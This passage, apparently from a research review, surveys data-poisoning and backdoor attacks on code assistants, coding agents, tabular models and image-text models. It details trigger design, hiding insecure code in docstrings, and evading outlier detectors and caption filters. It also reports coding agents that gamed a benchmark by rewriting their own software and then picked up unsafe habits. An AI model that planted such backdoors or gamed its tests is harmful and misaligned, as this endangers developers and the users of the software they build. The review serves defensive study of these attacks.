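Boucher and Anderson recall an attempt to plant such a flaw in the kernel, the core of an operating system, by changing "==" to "=". In many languages, "==" compares two values and "=" assigns one, so a line that seems to check whether a user is the administrator can instead make that user the administrator. Experienced developers noticed the change, but they were reviewing a proposed edit to a program they knew well. Checking 80,000 files in a training set for five minutes each would take one person more than three years of full-time work.

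Even a reviewer who finds the flaw may fix or delete it without suspecting an attack, since honest programmers make the same mistake. The reviewer then has no reason to look for more files from the same source.

### Poisoned code assistants

Code assistants learn from public programs, so they can learn insecure practices from them. In 2021, Schuster and colleagues poisoned two code-completion models. For example, they trained the models to suggest ECB, an insecure way of applying encryption, by adding files with ECB code to the training data.

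These files contained the insecure code openly. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether static analysis, which checks code without running it, could find such files. For one kind of flaw, an existing rule in the analysis tool Semgrep found every poisoned file.

The researchers then moved the insecure code into docstrings, passages of documentation inside a Python program. Because docstrings don't run, analysis tools usually ignore them, but a language model trains on them like any other text. This attack uses the part of the budget that comes from comments, which was about half of the total in the 20-line function.

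A plain text search can still find a known insecure line inside a docstring, so the poisoned files in the third attack, TrojanPuzzle, never contained the complete line. These files trained the model to copy a missing word from elsewhere in a program, so that it would complete the insecure line when a developer's code contained that word.

Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 350 million parameters on 80,000 Python files, including 160 poisoned ones, and tested four kinds of security flaw. For each piece of unfinished code, they counted the attack as successful if at least one of ten suggestions contained the intended flaw. The table gives average success rates, including those from tests with more clean files and with a model of 2.7 billion parameters.

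| Insecure code in the poisoned files | 80,000 files | 160,000 files | Larger model, 80,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, in working code | 41.9% | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| Complete, in docstrings | 41.3% | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| Incomplete, in docstrings (TrojanPuzzle) | 20.4% | 20.0% | 18.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the smaller model averaged about 4%. Hiding the code in docstrings barely reduced the attack's success, while leaving out part of the line halved it. Doubling the number of files halved the poison rate but made little difference, which again suggests that the number of poisoned items matters more than their share.

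The attacks worked best for flaws that were already common. In the researchers' full collection of 614,901 files, one of the insecure calls appeared 504 times and another only seven times, and the rare one was the hardest to teach. The easiest flaws to plant may therefore be those that already look like ordinary mistakes.

A statistical test could still detect the extra copies if the defender knew which call to count. The common call should appear about 66 times in 80,000 ordinary files, so 160 poisoned files with the complete line would more than triple the count. A search for duplicates might also find the poisoned files, because all 160 were near-copies of ten originals, but Aghakhani and colleagues expect that an attacker could make the copies less alike.

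Testing the finished models gave little sign of the poisoning. HumanEval is a set of 164 small programming problems. After the last round of training, the smaller poisoned models solved 9.6% of them within ten tries, compared with 10.9% for a clean model of the same size. The larger poisoned models did slightly better than their clean counterpart.

Repairing the poisoned model helped only partly. In tests on the most common flaw, the researchers removed neurons that were rarely active on clean code, then trained the model further on 10,000 clean files. TrojanPuzzle's success rate fell from 55% to 25%, and the rate for openly poisoned files fell from 80% to 55%. The repair worked less well when ten of the 10,000 files were poisoned.

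### What developers accept

A poisoned assistant does harm only if developers use its suggestions. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), researchers watched 30 professional developers write code for encryption, a database query and a system command. Ten had a tool that wrote whole passages from a description in English, ten had one that completed lines, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools ran on a model that the researchers had poisoned with the TrojanPuzzle method without telling the developers.

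The table shows how many solutions contained each flaw, with the share that came from the tool's suggestion in brackets.

| Flaw | Tool that writes passages | Tool that completes lines | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Unsafe database query | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Unsafe system command | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

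Nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote an unsafe database query, so for that task the poisoned tool mostly replaced one insecure solution with another. In the encryption and system command tasks, the tool that wrote passages of code made insecure code much more common.

Security knowledge gave limited protection. Four of the developers using that tool worked mainly in cybersecurity, and each accepted at least one insecure suggestion. Few people may know what to look for, since 91.9% of respondents to the researchers' earlier survey said they were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks on such tools.

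The percentages are rough because each group had only ten people. The developers also had a task to finish, so the study measures what people accept during ordinary work. Yang and colleagues' inspectors, by contrast, knew they were looking for poison. Noticing the flaw would not prove that anyone had poisoned the tool, because coding assistants can write vulnerable code without being poisoned. Oh and colleagues cite earlier tests in which about 40% of 1,689 programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive situations were vulnerable.

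### What tests and analysis miss

A defender can run code and check whether it does what it should, which isn't possible with photographs, recordings or prose. This exposes a lot of crude poison, such as programs that crash or give wrong answers. Many training sets are built without this check, partly because code from the web often depends on missing files. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the defective code from one data-poisoning service passed a public curation pipeline, because the pipeline does not check whether code is correct.

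Insecure code can pass functional tests. In the study with 30 developers, every solution but one passed them, including all those with planted flaws. A weak encryption mode still encrypts and decrypts correctly, and an unsafe database query returns the right students until someone enters text designed to change the query.

Random tests also tend to miss flaws that depend on rare conditions. Suppose a planted flaw unlocks a program when the user enters one particular number out of 4.3 billion. A million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of trying that number. Someone who reads the code might notice that condition at once, so reading and testing can catch different flaws.

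Static analysis can find a flaw without needing the input that triggers it, but it needs a rule for that kind of flaw. It is of little use when the attacker's code has no flaw. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons an assistant so that it recommends the company's own libraries over a competitor's. Each recommended program could be correct and secure.

The tests can also be the source of the poison. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), coding agents rewrote their own software to score better on a set of programming tasks. The researchers designed some of these tasks to encourage unsafe ways of reading YAML, a common format for settings files. The agents then read YAML unsafely in new tasks, although the safe method would have been enough.

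Explicit backdoors were harder to plant this way. One version of the attack failed completely on one of the three systems tested, but the best-scoring agent in another experiment wrote the backdoor into 12 of 30 new solutions. Tests therefore protect a model only if the defender can trust whoever wrote them.

### Agents that run code

With the older assistants, a developer had to accept an insecure suggestion and release the program before an attacker could exploit it. Coding agents can run commands themselves, which removes some of these steps.

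In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report from November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned that poisoned post-training data can hijack coding agents. According to the report, poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs code on someone else's computer. Hu and colleagues had obtained the same kind of behaviour by poisoning pretraining text. Developers often download post-training data, or models already trained on it, from other people, which gives attackers another way to poison a model.

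Post-training sets can be small enough to read. *Kerkoporta* (2026), another study of backdoored coding agents, used about 15,000 coding tasks in one stage of training and only 100 to 200 in the next. A team could review the smaller set, although each task may come with a long record of commands and results. *Kerkoporta* measures stealth by comparing the poisoned agent's scores on ordinary coding tasks with those of a clean one. Equal scores would show that the poisoned agent still works normally without the trigger, but not whether someone reading the training data would notice the poison.

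Attackers can also edit the finished model directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons could plant a backdoor in a capable agent. The most advanced AI agents could detect such edits by looking for unusual changes in the model's weights.

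## Tables: few values per row and no natural sense of what looks wrong

Reviewers have much less to go on in a table than in code, where someone who knows the language can read a line and work out what it does. If a nurse records a blood pressure of 128 and someone changes it to 130, both values look ordinary, and nobody can tell from the row which is right. But a simple rule can reject 31 February as a date of birth, although a valid date is only a few days away. Whether a change is noticeable therefore depends less on its size than on the column and what the reviewer knows about it.

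In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) applied the same attack to a photograph of a koala and a diabetes patient's record. The koala looked unchanged, but the differences between the two versions of the record were obvious. Seeing those differences requires both versions, which someone checking a training set usually doesn't have. Researchers have not agreed on a measure for that situation. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) point out in *CatBack* that tables have no accepted equivalent of the measures that papers on images and audio use to show that a trigger is hard to notice.

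### Seven criteria

He and colleagues propose seven criteria instead of a single limit like ε. The last column of the table follows from their definitions.

| Criterion | What it limits | Does checking it require the original row? |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Distance between the changed row and the original | Yes |
| Sparsity | Number of columns changed | Yes |
| Deviation | Distance, adjusted for how columns normally vary together | Yes |
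| Sensitivity | Changes to columns that normally vary little | Yes |
| Immutability | Changes to fixed fields, such as date of birth | Yes |
| Feasibility | Impossible or unrealistic values | No |
| Interdependency | Contradictions between columns | No |

To calculate sensitivity, He and colleagues divide the change in each column by that column's standard deviation and add up the results. If salaries have a standard deviation of $20,000, a change of $50 adds only 0.0025. If body temperatures have a standard deviation of 0.7 degrees, a change of 0.5 degrees adds about 0.7.

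Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations:

distance = √(δ V⁻¹ δᵀ)

Here δ lists the change in each column, and V describes how much the columns vary, separately and together. If height and weight have a correlation of 0.9, raising both by one standard deviation gives a distance of about 1.0. Raising height and lowering weight by the same amounts gives about 4.5, because tall people are rarely light.

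He and colleagues used the criteria to assess five attacks that alter the data given to a trained model. Four of these attacks came from research on images, and they often produced absurd rows. The attacks with reasonable success rates changed, on average, more than seven of the eight columns in a diabetes table. In a table used to predict reoffending, one attack turned an 80-year-old with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38, but left the age group as "greater than 45". A rule that compares the two age columns would reject that row.

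*TabAttackBench* (2025), a later benchmark, measures sparsity, proximity, deviation and sensitivity. All four need the original row, so a good score shows that an attack made small changes, but not that a reviewer who sees only the altered table would miss them. Immutability has a similar limit, since a changed date of birth looks wrong only to someone who knows the real one.

### 27 bits in a row of 12 columns

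Suppose a loan table has 12 columns. Four hold amounts in whole dollars, and the inspector accepts any change of up to $50 either way in each of them. The other eight must stay the same. Each amount then has 101 options, or 6.66 bits, so a row can carry up to about 27 bits. If the inspector judges each row separately, 100,000 rows can carry up to about 2.7 million bits.

Rounding the amounts in a table before training removes most of the signal hidden in them. Hiding a signal could change $1,230 to anything from $1,180 to $1,280, but after rounding to the nearest hundred, the amount can only be $1,200 or $1,300.

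| Rounding | Options per amount | Bits per row | Bits in 100,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 26.6 | 2.7 million |
| Nearest $10 | 11 | 13.8 | 1.4 million |
| Nearest $100 | 2 | 4 | 400,000 |

Rounding to the nearest hundred thus removes 85% of the budget and leaves 4 bits per row, too few for a 20-bit trigger. Rounding works less well if the inspector tolerates larger changes. With a limit of $500 either way, each amount still has 11 options after rounding, which gives 14 bits per row. Rounding also destroys information. This matters little for annual incomes, but in a column of small purchases it would turn everything under $50 into zero.

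Relations between columns also reduce the number of bits a row can hide. If the fourth amount is the total of the other three, the attacker can only choose three amounts freely, which leaves 20 bits. If applicants normally ask for loans in round hundreds, a request for $4,973 would stand out.

Many models treat an amount as a position on a scale, so they may have trouble learning a pattern in its last two digits. The published backdoors make larger changes.

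### Backdoors built from ordinary values

*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of trigger on neural networks designed for tables. One used a value well above the largest in the clean data. It worked at very low poison rates, but anyone who sorted the column would find it. The other set three columns to their most common values. Each value was ordinary, but no clean row contained all three together. This trigger needed a poison rate of up to 3%, and then worked almost every time in most tests.

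A combination of values can be as rare as a 20-bit trigger even if no single value is unusual. If three independent values each appear in 1% of rows, all three appear together in only one row in a million.

Most of these attacks also put false labels on the poisoned rows. A false label can expose a poisoned photograph, but nobody can tell from a loan applicant's row whether that person later repaid the loan. Attackers therefore have less need in tables for clean-label poison, which keeps the correct labels but requires more rows. In one test by Pleiter and colleagues, 37 poisoned rows with false labels worked about as well as 121 with correct labels.

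Health records contain more values per patient than a loan table. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) used data from intensive care patients, with 17 measurements in each of 48 hours. A patient's blood pressure varies during a stay but height does not, so they shaped the trigger for each measurement to follow that measurement's normal variation over time. They kept the change to each measurement within a Mahalanobis distance of 2, whereas ordinary random variation averages 6.9 over 48 hours. With less than 5% of the data poisoned, the trigger changed an average of 97% of the model's predictions of whether a patient would die. They compared plots visually to show that the changes are hard to notice, but did not test this with clinicians.

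In a similar task, *SoK* (2024), a review of healthcare AI security, reports that an attack succeeded 94% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned and a trigger limited to numbers that can plausibly change.

A missing measurement can also be a trigger. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of records, in which about 57% of the 816 cells are empty. If each cell were independently empty with that probability, the pattern of gaps could carry about 800 bits. Real patterns are more regular, so the researchers trained a neural network to generate realistic ones. With 0.4% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on the simplest model. The earlier attack needed 3% for the same result.

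The generated patterns resembled real ones about as closely as real ones resembled each other. However, the attack depends on the common practice of filling in missing values and also giving the model a record of which ones were missing. Leaving out that record should weaken the attack, but the model would lose useful information, since doctors order some tests only when they are worried.

### Poison that looks more ordinary than clean data

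CatBack, the attack by Tajalli and colleagues, can also change categories, such as a person's occupation. It converts each category to a number based on how common the category is, calculates one set of changes to add to every poisoned row, and then converts the numbers back to categories. Because the poisoned rows start with different values, they don't all end up with the same ones.

At a poison rate of 1%, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests. Tajalli and colleagues also uploaded poisoned tables to a Google service that cleans data and trains models automatically. With 2% of the rows poisoned, the attack worked at least 97% of the time on all five tables, and the service gave no warning. These tests assumed the attacker had the whole training set. When the attacker had only a tenth of it, the success rate stayed above 99% on the three largest tables but fell to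 between 52% and 83% on the smallest.

They then ran two common outlier detectors on the poisoned tables. Isolation Forest flags rows that are easy to separate from the rest, and DBSCAN flags rows with few close neighbours.

| Table and detector | Poisoned rows found | Clean rows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Census, Isolation Forest | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 |
| Census, DBSCAN | 94 of 520 | 14,204 of 25,528 |
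| Forest types, Isolation Forest | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 of 455,513 |
| Forest types, DBSCAN | 2,123 of 9,296 | 63,079 of 455,513 |

Isolation Forest found fewer poisoned rows than flagging the same number of rows at random would have, which is about ten in the census table and 186 in the other. DBSCAN flagged 56% of the clean census rows but only 18% of the poisoned ones. A likely reason is that CatBack pulls the poisoned rows towards the most common value in each column, so they look more typical than genuine rows. An outlier test will then mostly flag genuine rows.

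Detectors that examine a trained model have had mixed results. The spectral signature method, which Yang and colleagues used on poisoned code, separated most of the poisoned rows from clean ones in tests by Pleiter and colleagues, but it mostly failed when they chose values common within the target category instead of in the whole table. It also missed CatBack in more than three quarters of the cases Tajalli and colleagues tested.

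CatBack keeps each column within its normal range but doesn't check whether the columns are consistent. Domain rules might catch some of the rows it changes, for example if the attack changes a person's relationship to "husband" but leaves the sex as female.

### Poisoned rows that take effect immediately

Tabular foundation models don't need training on each new table. A user gives the model labelled rows, called the context, and the model uses them to predict the label of a new row. Anyone who can write to the table that supplies the context can therefore influence the next prediction.

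Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. The models had to tell attacks on computer networks from ordinary traffic. Each context had 2,000 labelled rows. The researchers poisoned between 0 and 20% of these rows and ran every test five times.

The backdoor attack added a trigger to some context rows and labelled them as harmless. With ten poisoned rows, 0.5% of the context, the models accepted 96% to 100% of malicious traffic carrying the trigger on both datasets. In the first dataset, every triggered attack passed once 40 rows were poisoned. Accuracy on ordinary rows stayed above 99% even with 400 poisoned rows.

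This trigger was extremely conspicuous. It set several columns to ten standard deviations above their averages, which a range check should catch in most columns. The result shows how readily the models learn from a few rows in their context, but not how well an attacker could hide those rows.

Nassiri and colleagues also tried attacks that leave the values in each row unchanged. Labelling malicious rows as harmless had little effect until the mislabelled rows made up 20% of the context. At that level, TabICL's accuracy fell to about 88% on one dataset and 87% on the other, while TabPFN-2.5 stayed at about 99% or higher. In another test, the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context, and favoured those closest to the opposite category. This had no consistent effect, although other ways of choosing rows might work better.

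A false label can do far more harm if the attacker knows which row the model will classify. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, placed exact copies of that row, with the wrong label, in the context. The table shows how often this reversed a correct prediction, averaged over 30 datasets with up to 2,400 context rows each.

| Mislabelled copies | TabICL | TabPFN |
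|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% |

The attacker copies real rows and changes only the label, which has two possible values, so one false bit per row was enough. When the copies kept the correct label, almost no predictions flipped. The attack hardly changed performance on other rows, so monitoring overall accuracy would not reveal it.

TabPFN predicts by giving each context row a weight and adding up the weights for each label. When one copy reversed a prediction, it received only 31% of the weight on average. But it also raised the combined weight of genuine rows with the wrong label from 11% to 45%.

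Poisoned rows can also change the predictions of conventional models. When Alparslan trained three such models on the poisoned rows, one mislabelled copy reversed 99% of predictions by a random forest, 52% by CatBoost and 2% by logistic regression. Nassiri and colleagues' backdoor had no effect on XGBoost, a common method based on decision trees, but they had trained XGBoost on clean data. Unlike conventional models, a foundation model can read a live table when it makes a prediction, and an attacker can delete the false row afterwards. Alparslan therefore recommends logging the context behind each prediction.

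### Rules, outlier tests and source records

Alparslan's attack is easy to detect. A search of the context for duplicates of the new row found every poisoned copy and raised an alarm for about 2% of clean rows. But as Alparslan acknowledges, a row that only resembles the target would escape this check. In the loan table, changing four amounts by up to $50 each gives more than 100 million near-copies. A check could instead look for rows within $50 in each amount, but it would raise more false alarms.

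The next table compares three broader kinds of inspection. Its entries follow from how each one works.

| Change | Domain rules | Outlier test | Comparison with source records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible date | Finds it | May find it | Finds it |
| Age 18 in the "over 45" group | Find it if a rule links the columns | May find it | Finds it |
| Value far above the normal range | Find it if a rule sets a limit | Usually finds it | Finds it |
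| Rare combination of common values | Usually miss it | Often misses it | Finds it |
| $47 added to an income | Miss it | Misses it | Finds it |
| False label on a genuine row | Usually miss it | Usually misses it | Finds it if the source records the outcome |
| False entry in the source itself | Find it only if it breaks a rule | Finds it only if it is unusual | Misses it |

Domain rules take little compute to run and can check every row without the original, but someone who understands the data has to write them. He et al. had to leave one attack out of their study because it required such rules as input, and their public datasets didn't come with enough background information to write them.

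Comparing rows with source records, such as bank statements or hospital files, is the most reliable check on edited rows, because the reviewer only has to see whether a value matches, not judge whether it looks suspicious. A sample is often enough at the poison rates many tabular backdoors use. If 1% of 100,000 rows are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 will contain ten of them on average and almost certainly at least one. If only ten rows are poisoned, a sample that size has about a 10% chance of including any. A context of 2,000 rows is easier to check. If ten of them are poisoned, a random sample of 500 has a 94% chance of including at least one.

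A bank or hospital that trains a model on its own data can make this comparison, but someone who downloads a public table usually can't, especially if the publisher has removed names to protect privacy. The comparison also fails if the attacker is the person who enters the records. Alparslan gives the example of an employee who records the outcomes of past applications and also submits one of their own. Adding a single copy of that application to the training data with the desired outcome would often change the prediction.

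## Datasets that combine modalities, and direct comparisons between them

Many training sets pair records that should agree, such as a picture and its caption or a recording and its transcript, so one can be checked against the other. An attacker can tamper with either record, and a model trained on both may apply what it learned from one to the other.

Few studies compare modalities directly. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, mapped the research on text, images, audio and video. Poison in one of these four could affect another in twelve combinations, and they found studies of six, none of which involved effects on audio. The survey did not treat code or tables as separate modalities.

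### The same poison rate for images, speech and text

*BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors on three tasks: sorting small photographs into ten categories, recognising spoken words, and deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. It poisoned 10% of the data for each task and tried four attacks per modality. The table gives the range of attack success rates without a defence and after two of the seven defences it tested.

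| | Photographs | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83–100% | 92–96% | 95–100% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 3–9% | 0.3–31% | 18–50% |
| Unlearning suspicious examples | 0–2% | 26–99% | 18–100% |

The task explains most of why fine-tuning seems to work worst against attacks on text. It has only two labels, so any mistake on a sentence outside the attacker's chosen category produces the label the attacker wanted. After fine-tuning, the text models misclassified 20% to 22% of ordinary sentences, so ordinary errors alone would give an attack success rate of about 20%. Three of the four text attacks ended up close to that rate.

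Unlearning, which looks for suspicious examples during training and reverses their effect, did well only on photographs. Even there it cut accuracy from about 77% to between 25% and 59%. Two other defences prune neurons by using a type of layer that the text model does not have, so their failure on text is weak evidence about text as a kind of data.

Finding the poisoned items was harder. STRIP, the detector that mixes inputs together, found 71% to 99% of poisoned sentences, but its published scores imply that less than 20% of the sentences it flagged were poisoned. Activation clustering groups items by their internal representation in the trained model. Its scores imply that about 9% of the items it flagged were poisoned, whatever the modality, which is no better than picking items at random from a set with 10% poison.

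The success rates without a defence don't show which modality is easiest to poison, because nearly every attack works at a poison rate of 10%, a thousand times that of the checkerboard attack on CLIP. The number of poisoned items also differs, from at most about 1,200 sentences to as many as 10,600 recordings, and for backdoors the number often matters more than the share. The triggers also weren't held to the same limit on how noticeable they could be. Yu and colleagues class three of the four image triggers as invisible and three of the four text triggers as visible, and they don't classify the audio triggers.

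### Text and image triggers in one model

*BackdoorVLM*, a 2025 benchmark, removes some of these differences by planting both kinds of trigger in the same models. It covers two open models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. About 1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. One planted behaviour was to refuse to answer whenever the trigger appeared.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
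|---|---|---|
| Added word or sentence | 100% | 99.9–100% |
| Small patch in the picture | 0% | 5.2% |
| Pattern blended into the whole picture | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| One particular picture | 99.9% | 94.9% |

Raising the poison rate to 5% increased the patch's success on LLaVA-1.5 from zero to 99.3%. Image triggers in these models therefore needed either more poisoned examples or a change to much more of the picture.

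Some poisoned examples contained both a text trigger and an image trigger, and the models learned mostly the text trigger. In the refusal tests, the text trigger alone worked at least 99.8% of the time, and the image trigger alone never worked.

*When One Modality Rules Them All* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance in a model that edits pictures from written instructions. They scored each trigger by how far it moved the result towards the attacker's chosen picture. Across 18 combinations of triggers and poison rates, the text triggers scored between 0.74 and 1.00 and the image triggers between 0.004 and 0.14. Using both kinds of trigger together gave no extra benefit.

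A picture can hide far more bits than a short instruction, but these models learned the text triggers more readily. Many of the text triggers were ordinary visible words, so the tests compare how easily a model learns a trigger, not how easily a person would miss it.

### Which half of an image-text model is weaker

CLIP has two encoders, networks that turn a picture or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of matching pictures and captions closer together. Someone can then search a picture collection by finding the pictures whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of a written query.

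Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, asked whether CLIP's image encoder or text encoder is more vulnerable to poisoning. They fine-tuned CLIP on a dataset in which 125 pairs, 0.08% of the total, matched captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. The fine-tuned model returned an aeroplane among the first five results for 86.4% of searches for sheep, compared with a baseline of 8.8% using randomly chosen queries.

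They then repeated the training with one or both encoders frozen, so that the frozen part could not learn from the poison.

| Encoders that could learn | Aeroplane is the first result | Aeroplane in the first ten | Average position of the first aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 28.0% | 93.6% | 2.2 |
| Image only | 20.0% | 92.0% | 3.0 |
| Text only | 25.6% | 91.2% | 3.5 |
| Neither | 0% | 3.2% | 47.9 |

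Yang and colleagues concluded that both encoders are vulnerable, but in different ways. Poisoning the text encoder ranked an aeroplane first more often, while poisoning the image encoder gave aeroplanes a better average rank. A second dataset, with boats and dogs, showed the same pattern. Both differences are tiny compared with the effect of freezing both encoders, so either encoder can learn the false link almost by itself.

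Every run used the same poisoned pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether pictures or captions are easier to alter unnoticed. Anyone who looked at one of these pairs would see the mismatch. The findings fit the earlier pattern for attacks without a trigger, where the share of poisoned data matters more than the count. At a fixed poison rate, results were much the same on the full second dataset, half of it and a quarter of it.

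*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 research agenda, cites this work as a sign that modalities may differ in robustness and calls for more research on the question.

### Better captions make stronger poison

*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later improved the captions by selecting ones whose background details fit the target category, then using a model to write more of them. A caption taken from another picture often describes a background that doesn't fit, which weakens the false link.

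They trained CLIP from scratch on a million image-caption pairs and tried to make it misclassify 24 chosen pictures, with 35 poisoned captions for each. The attack worked on 23 pictures, compared with 15 for the simpler method of Yang and colleagues. Three defences designed for CLIP reduced the success rate from 96% to between 64% and 75%.

A text filter would help little here. The poisoned captions had an average perplexity of 409, while the original web captions averaged 755 because many web captions are carelessly written. A filter that rejects high-perplexity text would remove more of the genuine captions than the poisoned ones.

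Yao and colleagues also planted backdoors through captions, using a rare word as the trigger. When they poisoned 100 pairs in a million, 93% of queries containing that word returned a picture from the attacker's category as the top result.

### How a weakness crosses from one modality to another

Models that handle several modalities usually convert them into a shared representation. A photograph of a dog, the word "dog" and a recording of barking become similar lists of numbers, so what the model learns about dogs from one can apply to the others. Poisoned pictures that train the model to give a certain answer can therefore also make it give that answer to sounds or text with similar representations.

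In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with connectors, small networks that translate an encoder's output into a form a language model can use. Developers can download a connector separately and combine it with an encoder and a language model from other sources. The researchers planted a backdoor in a connector using one item and 49 variants of it, all from one modality, then tried to trigger it with inputs from the other modalities.

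Triggers in the same modality as the poison activated the backdoor up to 99.9% of the time, and most cross-modal combinations succeeded more than 95% of the time. The lowest success rate on the two main models was 74.5%, when images triggered a backdoor planted through audio. On a third model with another type of connector, the two cross-modal combinations succeeded 61% and 89% of the time. Ordinary inputs never activated the backdoor.

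This attacker supplies part of the model, so they have much more control than someone who posts data on the web. The inputs also needed specially calculated changes. For images, these went up to 32/255, four times the level that most people noticed in the bird test. For text, the researchers changed the embedding directly, and they acknowledge that the altered embedding may not correspond to any real sentence.

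*Under the Skin* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which images could activate a backdoor planted through text, in some cases more effectively than the original text trigger.

Checking one modality in a paired dataset therefore does not show that the other is safe. A reviewer could read every caption, find nothing wrong and still approve poisoned images that make the model respond badly to certain texts. Similarly, filtering text inputs after training may fail if an attacker can send an image or a recording instead.

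### Checking the picture against the caption

A defender can also check an image and its caption against each other. At the entropy of human tweets, a 15-token caption can hide about 44 bits. Requiring the caption to name the correct subject out of 1,000 possibilities removes only log₂ 1,000, or about 10, of those bits, but attacks that use false captions depend on them. The check leaves the other 34 bits in the caption and nearly all of the hidden bits in the image.

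Yang and colleagues tested such a check by using a separate CLIP model to measure the distance between each picture and its caption. Clean pairs clustered around 0.75 and poisoned pairs around 0.85, so the researchers removed every pair above 0.80. When a model was trained on the remaining pairs, the first aeroplane in a search for sheep appeared at position 49 on average instead of 2, and ordinary searches worked as well as before. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) proposes another version, in which a model writes its own caption for each picture and compares it with the one supplied.

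An attacker can get past both checks by keeping each caption consistent with its image. In *Shadowcast* (2024), as in Nightshade, the captions match what the pictures visibly show, and only faint changes to the pixels carry the attack.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) searches the whole dataset for signs of poisoning. A small number of poisoned image-caption pairs can change a model only if they all push it in the same direction, and this leaves traces. For example, the same phrase may recur beside unrelated pictures, or a picture may closely resemble others whose captions describe something else. TraceGuard ranks all pairs on six measures of such traces and removes those that rank near the top on several. Using it doesn't require knowing the attack or the poison rate.

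The researchers compared it with existing filters on 19 attacks. CLIPScore measures how well each caption fits its picture, and VDC uses vision-language models to judge whether they are consistent.

| Filter | Poisoned pairs removed | Clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |

CLIPScore found none of the Shadowcast pairs, while TraceGuard found all of them. In models trained on data filtered by TraceGuard, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

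Removing most of the poisoned pairs did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the ToxicTextCLIP pairs, but the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 93.1% without the filter. In a separate test, removing every poisoned pair reduced the success rate to 1.55%. CLIPScore found slightly more of the ToxicTextCLIP pairs, 93.7%, because a fluent caption can still be wrong for its picture.

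Li and colleagues also tested attackers who know how TraceGuard works. One attacker changed both the pictures and the wording, and the filter found only 1% of the poison. But these changes also cut the attack's success rate without any filter from 87.4% to 8.1%. Another attacker did better by alternating between two phrasings. TraceGuard found 12.7% of that poison, and the attack succeeded 16.5% of the time after filtering, up from 1.6%.

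Low poison rates are a more serious problem for web data. TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5%, and an outsider can rarely control even 0.1% of a large dataset. It also removed 5% to 10% of the data in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% in one that mixed several sources. It is therefore more useful for a fine-tuning set from an untrusted supplier than for hundreds of millions of crawled pairs.

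### Why there is no common scale

Each field measures hidden changes in units that suit its own data. Some units, such as ε, decibels and the number of changed columns, measure distance from an original, but bits per token can be calculated without one. In their connector study, Wang and colleagues had to set separate limits of up to 32/255 for images and 0.1 for audio features, and there is no evidence that people would find changes of these sizes equally noticeable.

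Decibel figures for images and audio are not directly comparable because they use different reference levels. PSNR, used for images, compares the change with the maximum brightness of 255, whereas the signal-to-noise ratio used for audio compares it with the strength of the recording. Changing every pixel value by 8 levels gives a PSNR of 30 dB. If the values in that image typically differ from their average by 50 levels, the audio method would give 16 dB for the same change.

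Converting everything to bits makes capacities comparable only if the method of inspection is also specified. The photograph that can hold 500,000 bits at 45 dB can hold practically none if it is checked against a hash. Comparing that photograph with a table row that someone checks against bank statements would reveal almost nothing about the two kinds of data, because the inspections differ.

A fair comparison keeps the attacker's task and the inspector the same. If the attacker edits someone else's item and a person inspects only the edited version, without software, the estimated hidden capacity is about 500,000 bits for the photograph, 86,000 for a second of speech, 118 for 20 lines of code, 50 for a 500-token article and 27 for a table row. All exceed the 20 bits that a trigger needs.

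Speech can carry more than 700 times as many hidden bits as code, and reasonable changes in the assumptions would not close that gap. The order of the last three is much less certain. The function could carry only 58 bits without its comments, and the table row could carry 40 bits if the reviewer accepted changes of $500 instead of $50.

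## How far people and automated filters can inspect a training set

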